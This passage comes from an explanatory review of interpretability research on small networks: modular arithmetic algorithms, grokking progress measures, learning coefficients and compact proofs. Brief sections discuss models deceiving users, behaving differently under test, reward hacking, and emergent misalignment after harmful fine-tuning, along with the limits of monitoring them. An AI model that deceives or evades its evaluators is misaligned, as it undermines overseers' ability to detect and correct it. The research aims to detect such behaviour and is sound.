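Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 new S₅ networks, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. Using the coset account, the minimum they could prove was 0% for every network. Using their own account, it was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. A minimum of 0% doesn't prove an explanation false, and they acknowledged that they might have translated the coset account too pessimistically. But when they inspected the networks for which their own account had failed to give a useful minimum, many did deviate from it.

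They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be true. The results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but Stander and colleagues' results supported it less strongly than they had seemed to.

### Attempts at a single account

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number on both lists is 10.

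These lists are cosets, and a prime modulus such as 113 has no useful ones. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, runs of numbers that sit next to each other on a wave of a given frequency. In the modulo-113 network, numbers eight apart are neighbours at frequency 14, so 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66 form an approximate coset. Neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to such runs, and the correct answer is where the runs for all the frequencies overlap.

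This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it adds up $m$ cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, so that the correct answer scores $m$. McCracken and colleagues proved that the correct answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of one tenth, four frequencies are enough at $n = 113$, and six at a modulus ten times as large. This fits the small number of frequencies that transformers use. The network in which He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies had no trainable embedding. McCracken and colleagues found that adding one, or adding a second layer, reduces the number to a handful. They do not know why.

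The experiments covered networks with one to four layers and various moduli. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$. In many networks, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use them.

The algorithm is abstract enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza, so it does not specify how a particular network carries it out. The evidence that it extends beyond addition is weaker. For rearrangements, McCracken and colleagues relied on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits, which Wu and colleagues had already found to be an incomplete explanation.

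The follow-up *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had already added the angles, as in a pure Clock, the inputs to the neurons at one frequency would form a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as expected of a Pizza. Neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a mark of the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable in this respect.

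The follow-up makes a good case that the pure Clock does not arise in these networks. Nanda and colleagues' analysis had already suggested this, since attention did only part of the multiplication in their network. But the differences in gradients and scores that Zhong and colleagues measured also need an explanation. The remaining dispute is partly about how much two procedures can differ before they count as two algorithms.

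### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

Small transformers also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but the method they learned had looked much messier. Doshi et al. (2024) and Furuta et al. (2024) reported that the solutions used all the frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this result came from analyzing the networks with the wrong Fourier transform.

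Replacing each number with an exponent turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. So 2 is 3², 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, or 5, which matches 12 mod 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and relabelling every nonzero number by its discrete logarithm turns the multiplication table modulo 7 into the addition table modulo 6.

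Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the same settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embedding and none of the 512 neurons followed a single wave. When he ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons followed a single wave. He found the same pattern for ten primes and, at 113, in about 80% of training runs. He examined patterns in weights and activations but did not intervene on them, so his evidence is open to the same doubts as the early evidence for representations. Still, such a specific reordering probably would not produce such regular waves if the network were not using it.

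Relabelling does not work as neatly when the modulus is not prime, because some multiplications cannot be undone. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied multiplication modulo 165 and sorted the numbers by the largest factor they share with 165. This produces eight classes, each of which is a group. Within the larger classes, a few frequencies again accounted for most of the embedding. The researchers propose that the network first identifies the class of the answer and then does the calculation within that class.

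### What this means for detecting deception

A mistaken explanation did little harm in these disputes, because researchers could check every answer the networks gave and the competing explanations all predicted the same correct answers. The predictions of the Clock and Pizza algorithms clearly differed only on finer details, such as the size of the scores or what happens when researchers delete most of the circles.

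Such ambiguity could do more harm if the question were whether a model deceives its users. Suppose an auditor finds a direction in the activations that is strong whenever the model makes a false statement, and removing it makes the model more truthful. The direction might represent an intention to deceive, or only that the statement is false, or that the model is playing a fictional character. All three explanations could fit every prompt in the test and still imply different behaviour in untested situations.

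Researchers can also miss a mechanism, as they did with multiplication. A search for deception might therefore find nothing only because it used the wrong coordinates.

More interventions do not necessarily settle which algorithm a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several different algorithms also passed causal tests for matching the same network. Barez and colleagues note that in larger models, a researcher who finds a component that retrieves a fact often cannot tell whether other mechanisms also help retrieve it.

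One response is to lower the standard and accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the model's behaviour. The Clock and the Pizza would both meet this standard for many purposes. But people would still have to test the explanation under the conditions in which they will rely on it, and those are hard to reproduce when the concern is that a model behaves differently under test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers what happens when someone files a circuit as evidence instead of publishing it as research. In its comparison, equally defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

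The disputes can also be read more optimistically, as a young science working properly. Each team reproduced the earlier set-up or reused published networks, then devised a new test of the previous explanation. Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. Wu and colleagues discovered the gaps in their own account because their proofs failed. By the end, researchers knew considerably more about these networks than they had in early 2023, and they knew which kinds of evidence had misled them.

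This is a fair defence of the research, but the corrections were slow even on a task with known answers. Wu and colleagues' account of the S₅ networks came 20 months after the first one, and it explains about half of those networks. Some of the tests also apply only to arithmetic. Distance irrelevance, for example, requires two numbers to subtract. Researchers who study deception can adopt the practice of looking for a rival explanation and a test that distinguishes it from their own, but they will have to devise the tests themselves.

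## Measuring training to foresee sudden changes

Nanda and colleagues used the modulo-113 network to test whether developers could watch an ability form before it affects test scores. One of their motivating examples was Pan et al.'s (2022) finding that making a model as little as 30% larger can lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in how people measure its performance.

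A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily during training while accuracy seems to jump. Nanda and colleagues took the idea from Barak et al. (2022) and required the quantity to move before the jump and be causally linked to it.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures for the modulo-113 network, both starting from the logits. For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs of inputs fill a 113 by 113 grid, and a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of 12,769 waves in $a$ and $b$. The finished network adds using waves in $a + b$ at only five frequencies.

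Restricted loss is the loss calculated using only those waves and a constant, with everything else set to zero. A low value means the generalising algorithm works well on its own.

To calculate excluded loss, the researchers do the reverse. They delete the five frequencies and measure the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should be spread over thousands of waves, so the deletion should hardly affect a network that has only memorised, but it ruins the training answers if the network gets them from the algorithm.

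The researchers computed both measures throughout training and found three phases:

| | Memorisation (passes 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen sums | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls | falls sharply |

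During circuit formation, which lasts about 8,000 passes, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with calculated ones. Excluded loss shows this change, while training loss stays flat. Loss on unseen sums also stays flat, because the remaining memorised components still produce wrong scores for those sums. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes the memorised components.

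This result ruled out one explanation of grokking, that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. The network had instead been making steady progress towards the solution that generalises.

### Why the measures gave no advance warning

Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. They needed to know that it used waves, and at which five frequencies. The frequencies vary between training runs, so even someone who knew the algorithm could not reuse the same five for another run.

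The team also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few waves, which can be measured without knowing the waves' frequencies. But the sharp rise in concentration came during cleanup, when the loss on unseen sums was already dropping.

In their 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and that they lacked any general notion of a critical point that would let them predict the transition beforehand. They called themselves "cautiously optimistic", and their appendix considers three ways the approach might still help with large models. Researchers might reverse-engineer large models well enough to repeat the analysis, use mechanisms from small models to decide what to measure in large ones, or find measures that work for any task and require no human understanding.

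Nanda had been more guarded about grokking itself in 2022. He thought it was probably not relevant to large models, which are rarely trained on the same example twice, but that its suddenness might carry over. He had trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, with so many possible pairs that training almost never repeated one. The network improved on unseen sums and training sums together, so it did not grok, but it learned each of the six output digits abruptly and at a separate time. When he limited the training data to 700 examples, the network did grok.

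Nanda suspected that such sudden steps are common because the parts of a circuit are useful only in combination. Training reinforces each part only weakly while the others are poor, and as the parts improve, they speed one another up. A large model's smooth loss curve could be the sum of many such steps. If deception developed this way, a model might become good at it between two of a developer's regular tests, so the developer would never catch it deceiving badly. Nanda called this highly speculative, because many circuits might contribute to deception, in which case it could develop gradually.

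Restricted and excluded loss also don't show where in the network the change happens. In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) trained 12 two-layer transformers to add modulo 47, along with matched networks that had too little data to generalise. Yang measured how much each component contributed just before and just after the transition. In all 12 runs, attention already contributed more than the MLP layers to training performance while the network was still memorising. This is the opposite of what a recent theory predicted, that the MLP layers memorise first and attention then takes over. On unseen sums, the contributions of the embeddings, attention and MLP layers all rose by similar amounts, so no single component stood out as the one to monitor.

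### Why the generalising circuit wins

Training loss can't distinguish a network that has memorised its examples from one that has learned the rule, and Nanda expected it to be similarly hard to tell deceptive models from aligned ones. Predicting which solution training will favour would therefore help.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation of grokking in networks trained with weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Lower loss requires larger logits, while weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually favours the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In a simple simulation with two lookup tables, the delay before generalisation vanished when both tables were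 equally quick to learn, and the loss on unseen examples never fell when the generalising table was less efficient.

The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly already handles them, so generalising becomes more efficient than memorising above some critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues checked this on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113. They trained some on random answers, so that memorising was the only option, and others on enough data that nearly all of the logits came from the trigonometric algorithm. As the amount of data grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalising ones did not.

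The theory also led the researchers to two effects that nobody had reported. They called the first ungrokking. When they took a network that had learned the whole table and continued training it on only a small part, its accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero if that part was small enough. The threshold size was the same for all the strengths of weight decay they tried, as the theory had predicted. The other effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, roughly 12 to 16% of the table, and at least six ended in this state, one of which reached 83% accuracy.

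Because the predictions could easily have failed, this is much better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. But the predictions concern where a network ends up, and Varma and colleagues left open why generalising circuits develop slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as data becomes scarce. They also noted that grokking can occur without weight decay, which their theory does not cover. For realistic models, they expected many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. The sharp transition in arithmetic requires that no circuits fall between the slow, efficient ones and the quick, inefficient ones.

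### The local learning coefficient

Unlike circuit efficiency, the local learning coefficient does not require researchers to know what the competing circuits are. It measures how freely the weights can change without making the loss worse. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Watanabe set out in 2009 for models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions.

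Suppose training has reached weights $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are constants and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

With a single weight and a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable settings run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. If $\epsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the acceptable range shrinks tenfold in the first case, from 0.2 to 0.02, but only from about 0.63 to 0.2 in the second. If the loss rises quadratically with each of $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, so researchers read $\lambda$ as an effective count of parameters and a low value as a sign of a simple solution.

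The theory also states a preference between solutions. A statistician who weighs all possible settings against $n$ examples will favour the region with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss there. If two regions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller coefficient wins.

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a practical way to estimate it. The method moves the weights randomly near their current position, with a pull towards low loss, and measures the average rise in loss. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate.

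Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this estimate to a language model with two attention layers and about three million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model. It learned which token tends to follow which in the first 900 steps, and common phrases by step 6,500. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that work together to continue repeated text. For example, if "Dursley" occurred earlier, the circuit helps to complete the name after its first letter. They found no significant change in the final stage.

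This improves on restricted loss, because the coefficient responded to the induction circuit without anyone having specified what such a circuit looks like. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that someone still has to interpret any change the coefficient reveals. If the curve bent the same way for a harmless skill and a dangerous one, a safety team would learn from it only when to inspect the model. The researchers expected the coefficient to register only large changes, and they had not shown that changes in it cause changes in the model.

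The researchers did find that the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500, ahead of any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But to see this, they had to know which heads to look at, which they learned from the later model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) narrowed the measurement to individual attention heads, which at least shows where a change is taking place.

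Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) later returned to modular addition in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, deriving formulas for the coefficient in a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. They report that the generalising solution has a lower coefficient than the memorising one, and that estimates made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation. They note that the coefficient ranks the two solutions, but the training procedure determines when the network moves between them. Watanabe's theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the examples stay the same and only training continues.

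### Predicting the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, addressed the timing directly. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, and a quantity that shrinks by a fixed fraction takes a time proportional to a logarithm to get from one size to another. If a memorising network has large weights and a generalising one has small weights, the delay should be about as long as it takes to shrink from the first size to the second:

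$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}\right).$$

The left side is the number of steps between memorising and generalising. The two norms measure the overall size of the weights at those points, and $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage, which in the simplest case is the learning rate times the weight decay. $\Theta$ means that the formula holds up to a constant factor. With $\gamma = 0.001$ and the measured ratios of 7.5 to 28.5, the formula gives about 2,000 to 3,350 steps before applying the constant factor.

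Truong and colleagues tested the law on 293 training runs. The delay varied inversely with weight decay and learning rate, as the law predicts, and it correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the ratio. On another task, sparse parity, the weights were larger after generalisation than at memorisation. The law predicts no delay in that case, and none occurred in any of the 15 runs.

They also used the law to forecast, when a network finishes memorising, how long it will take to generalise. Across 60 runs, the predicted delay was wrong by 34.6% on average, so a forecast for a delay of 10,000 steps would typically miss by about 3,500. That is accurate enough to decide whether to continue a training run. But the formula includes the size of the weights after generalisation, which has to be estimated in advance. It also gives an infinite delay when there is no weight decay, although the network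 in Power and colleagues' million-step run eventually generalised without it.

A larger difficulty is that the forecast assumes there is a better solution for the network to move to. Researchers know that one exists for modular addition, but not every run finds it. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tried to explain the time to grok by analogy with the speed of chemical reactions, and its analysis covered only the 168 runs (33.6% of the total) in which grokking occurred. Someone worried about a dangerous ability would first need to know whether it will appear.

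Another possible warning sign comes from physics, where some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer derived such a signal for training the same year. It applies to second-order transitions, in which a system changes continuously through the critical point. Cullen and colleagues, however, cite work that models grokking as a first-order transition, a jump between two competing states, and such a jump can happen without any slowing down beforehand.

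### Grokking in a seven-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights whose developers published copies from many points in its training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each input.

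Li and colleagues tested ten evenly spaced copies in four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. For each area, they used 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 test questions. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. Because a partly trained model doesn't follow instructions well, they gave each copy a little extra training before testing it on the questions.

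The model grokked piecemeal. It memorised different passages at different times, and accuracy on related questions improved later, with a longer lag for mathematics and code. To find out what changed in between, the researchers recorded the sequence of experts that each input passed through. They counted the edits needed to turn one input's sequence into another's and measured how smoothly the choice of experts carried over from layer to layer. After memorisation, the sequences became more alike and the transitions smoother, even though the loss had stopped falling.

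Both measures followed test accuracy closely. Across the four areas, the correlations were between −0.93 and −0.98 for the number of edits and between 0.92 and 0.99 for smoothness. Training loss followed test accuracy much less closely, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.79. The measures need only training data, so they could save developers much testing.

These measures cannot yet be relied on to warn of sudden changes. Li and colleagues calculated the correlations only from copies of the model saved after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they show only that the measures track an improvement already under way. Each correlation also rests on at most ten points, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly. Some of the apparent suddenness comes from grouping test questions by the training step from which the model answered them consistently, since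 a group selected that way will show a jump at that step. "Memorised" also has a looser meaning here, since OLMoE saw most of its data about once.

The study borrows an idea from the arithmetic work. Li and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues among the evidence that structured mechanisms form during grokking, and they looked for something similar in the routing. They did not use restricted or excluded loss, and neither measure has an obvious equivalent for common-sense questions. They tracked ordinary benchmark skills rather than dangerous abilities.

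### Sudden changes during harmful fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a change that matters directly for safety. Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated questions. Turner et al. (2025) produced the same effect in a much simpler set-up. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, and limited that addition to a single direction. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the model learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition was visible in both its weights and its behaviour.

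If that pattern were reliable, a developer could monitor the weights during fine-tuning and stop when they changed direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) tested the pattern on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with about 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the sequence with the two kinds of advice swapped. Every 25 steps they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another language model graded the answers.

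To detect a turn in the weights, researchers compared each saved copy with the copies five steps before and after it. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector from the current weights back to the earlier ones and the vector forward to the later ones. The similarity is −1 if training is moving in a straight line, because the vectors point in opposite directions, and +1 if training doubles back on itself.

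The model became misaligned, and this measure spiked at around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the training updates was no more informative.

Another finding by Rao and colleagues shows how easily such experiments can mislead. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment and even protect it against a second round of risky advice. But they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

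Their results show that a turn in the weights is not a reliable warning sign. But they concentrated on one model and one kind of advice, so Turner et al. may still be right about their own set-up. The measure owes little to research on modular addition, since it does not require knowing what the weights compute and uses neither of Nanda and colleagues' losses. The two lines of work share the vocabulary of phase transitions and one researcher, Nanda, who co-authored the work with Turner.

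*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* predicts that, during fine-tuning, a model's behaviour will change some time after the training updates reach their peak size. The delay follows a law from the same line of work as Truong and colleagues' formula. Such a warning would leave time to intervene. But the paper has not yet proved rigorous limits on the delay in this setting, and Rao and colleagues' experiments showed no clear peak from which to measure it.

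## Proving what a network will do from an explanation of its weights

Researchers hoped that reverse engineering would provide guarantees about a network's behaviour, as well as warnings of sudden changes. Engineers already use formal verification to prove mathematically that some ordinary software meets its specification. Most earlier attempts to verify neural networks proved much narrower properties, such as that small changes to one particular input don't change the output.

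### Compact proofs

Running a network on every possible input and counting the correct answers proves how accurate it is. This is feasible for a table of sums, but there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using an explanation of the network to construct a shorter proof.

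A compact proof is a computation $C$ over the weights of a network $M$, together with a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy:

$$C(M) \le \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big].$$

Here $t$ is an input drawn from a distribution $D$, $l$ is its correct answer, and $f$ is 1 if the network gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the right-hand side is the network's accuracy. The argument has to hold for any weights, so researchers need to make it only once. Running $C$ on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy, and researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

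A proof that a network's accuracy is at least zero is as short as a proof can be, but it guarantees nothing about performance. Finding the exact accuracy by trying every input takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation is useful between these extremes because it suggests which parts of the network a proof can simplify. The proof has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

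### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried to prove what a network will do from an explanation of its weights, using small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks, which were 99.92% accurate on average, and devised 102 proof strategies. They also checked the method on 604 networks that read sequences of other lengths.

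Each network had a single attention head and no MLP layer. The head gave larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. It then copied whatever it attended to, so the largest number dominated the output.

This explanation shortens the proof because attention produces a weighted average. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the network has to favour 40 over the distractors 12 and 7. If it succeeds when both distractors are 12 and when both are 7, it also succeeds with one of each. (The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer at that position.) A proof can therefore check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs check only pairs, by analysing different parts of the network separately and adding up their worst cases.

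| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, with a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the guarantee falls quickly. Suppose one part of the network does most harm when the last number is 3, and another part when it is 50. No input ends in both, but a proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for both at once. The correction in the third row reduces this problem by subtracting the average effect of the last number from one part and adding it to the other before looking for the worst case. This doubles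 the guarantee with roughly the same amount of computation.

For each proof, Gross and colleagues also estimated how many unexplained numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely. The estimate was about a billion for the brute-force proof, about 16,000 for the second proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

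### Why small errors compound

In these networks, the product of four matrices determines how much attention each number receives. The strongest pattern in this product, in which attention rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can therefore approximate the product by this pattern alone with little error.

Simplifying the matrices before multiplying them would reduce the computation further. Each simplification introduces only a small error, but the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the most damaging way possible. Gross and colleagues found that this made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which left the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid the problem, but it requires the computation that the simplifications were meant to save.

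The difficulty is likely much worse in deep networks. If each of 100 layers could magnify an error by 10%, a worst-case proof would have to allow for almost 14,000-fold growth, even if the errors mostly cancelled in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. If so, better reverse engineering would not solve the problem, because there would be no further structure to find.

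The proofs may be more useful for grading explanations than for certifying networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a wrong explanation usually gives a poor bound and a needlessly complicated one gives a long proof. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used the proofs this way in the dispute over networks that learn group operations.

### The integral inside the MLP layer

Gross and colleagues' networks had no MLP layer, and MLP layers are harder to bound because their neurons are non-linear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in networks that add modulo 59 with fixed attention, the design that learns the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had shown that the MLP layer in such a network doubles an angle by running the layer on all the inputs. Yip and colleagues wanted to derive this from the weights, using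 an amount of computation that grew only with the number of weights.

Each neuron mostly follows one frequency, and its output phase is twice its input phase. He and colleagues' theory later explained why training produces this doubling. Leaving aside a factor that is the same for every neuron at that frequency, a neuron with input phase $\phi$ contributes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)$$

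to the score of a candidate answer $c$, multiplied by a weight of its own.

Now imagine drawing this expression as a curve, with $\phi$ along the horizontal axis. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, the curve determines its height, and the neuron's weight determines its width. When the layer adds up its neurons, it adds up the areas of the rectangles, which is the textbook way to approximate the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral that can be solved exactly:

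$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, which peaks at the correct answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, but their phases are spread fairly evenly. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the phases at one frequency were about three degrees apart on average.

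The integral also makes a proof possible, because known methods can bound the error of approximating an integral with rectangles. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half, which they could handle directly, and an absolute value. The curve for the absolute value has a slope of at most 2 for any $a$, $b$ and $c$, so at a distance $d$ from a neuron's phase, it differs from the top of the rectangle by at most $2d$. They add up these bounds, plus a small one for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly doubled. This takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every input.

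The guarantee was loose. At the network's four main frequencies, the true error of the approximation was between 3% and 5%, while the proved maximum was between 48% and 70%. Gaps between some rectangles partly cancel overlaps between others, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to account for this without a lot of computation. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Where the approximation was accurate in these networks, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method. All of these figures are for the output of the MLP layer, and none is a proved minimum accuracy for the whole network.

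The work also solved a puzzle about the Pizza. When Yip and colleagues compared the network's complete scores with both formulas, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula only 86%, although this design should not be able to implement the Clock. They traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds

$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

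to the score, up to a constant. For numbers almost opposite each other on the circle, the Pizza's worst case, $\cos(w(a-b))$ is close to −1, so this term favours the correct answer. The earlier analysis had missed this compensation.

### Extracting the algorithm as code

Another plan is to extract the network's algorithm as ordinary code, prove that the code meets a specification, and run the code instead of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that AI could automate both the extraction and the proofs. People would not need to trust the AI that did this work, because a simple program can check a finished proof.

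*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that automatically extracts the algorithm a small network has learned. It uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory called the hidden state. MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then looks for clusters among the hidden states. A network that adds binary numbers, for example, has four clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the digit to carry. MIPS labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, searches for the shortest formulas that link them, and writes the result as a Python program.

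Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Today's language models are much better programmers, so these results are a poor guide to how they would compare with MIPS. The comparison also matters less for safety, because a program that a language model writes from examples doesn't show how another network works.

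The 52% success rate overstates how well MIPS works, because Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. The tasks also involved only whole numbers and bits, so the hidden states could form neat clusters. Even then, MIPS labels clusters with bits by trying every possible assignment, and the number of assignments rises from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four. Nobody knows whether short programs could reproduce most of what a language model does. If the extracted code only approximates the network, a proof about the code does not apply to the network, and replacing the network with the code would lose whatever the code left out.

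### Small networks that remain unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that perform simple tasks on sequences and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network its researchers believed they more or less understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but failed.

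This sounds odd beside the network that adds modulo 113, which has over 130,000 weights in its MLP layer alone. The difference is partly that a few waves describe most of that network, and partly that ARC uses a stricter standard. Under that standard, an explanation must make it possible to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights, without extrapolating from sample inputs. For practical purposes, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC also counts, in bits, every fact about the weights that had to be checked for the explanation and could not have been predicted. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied.

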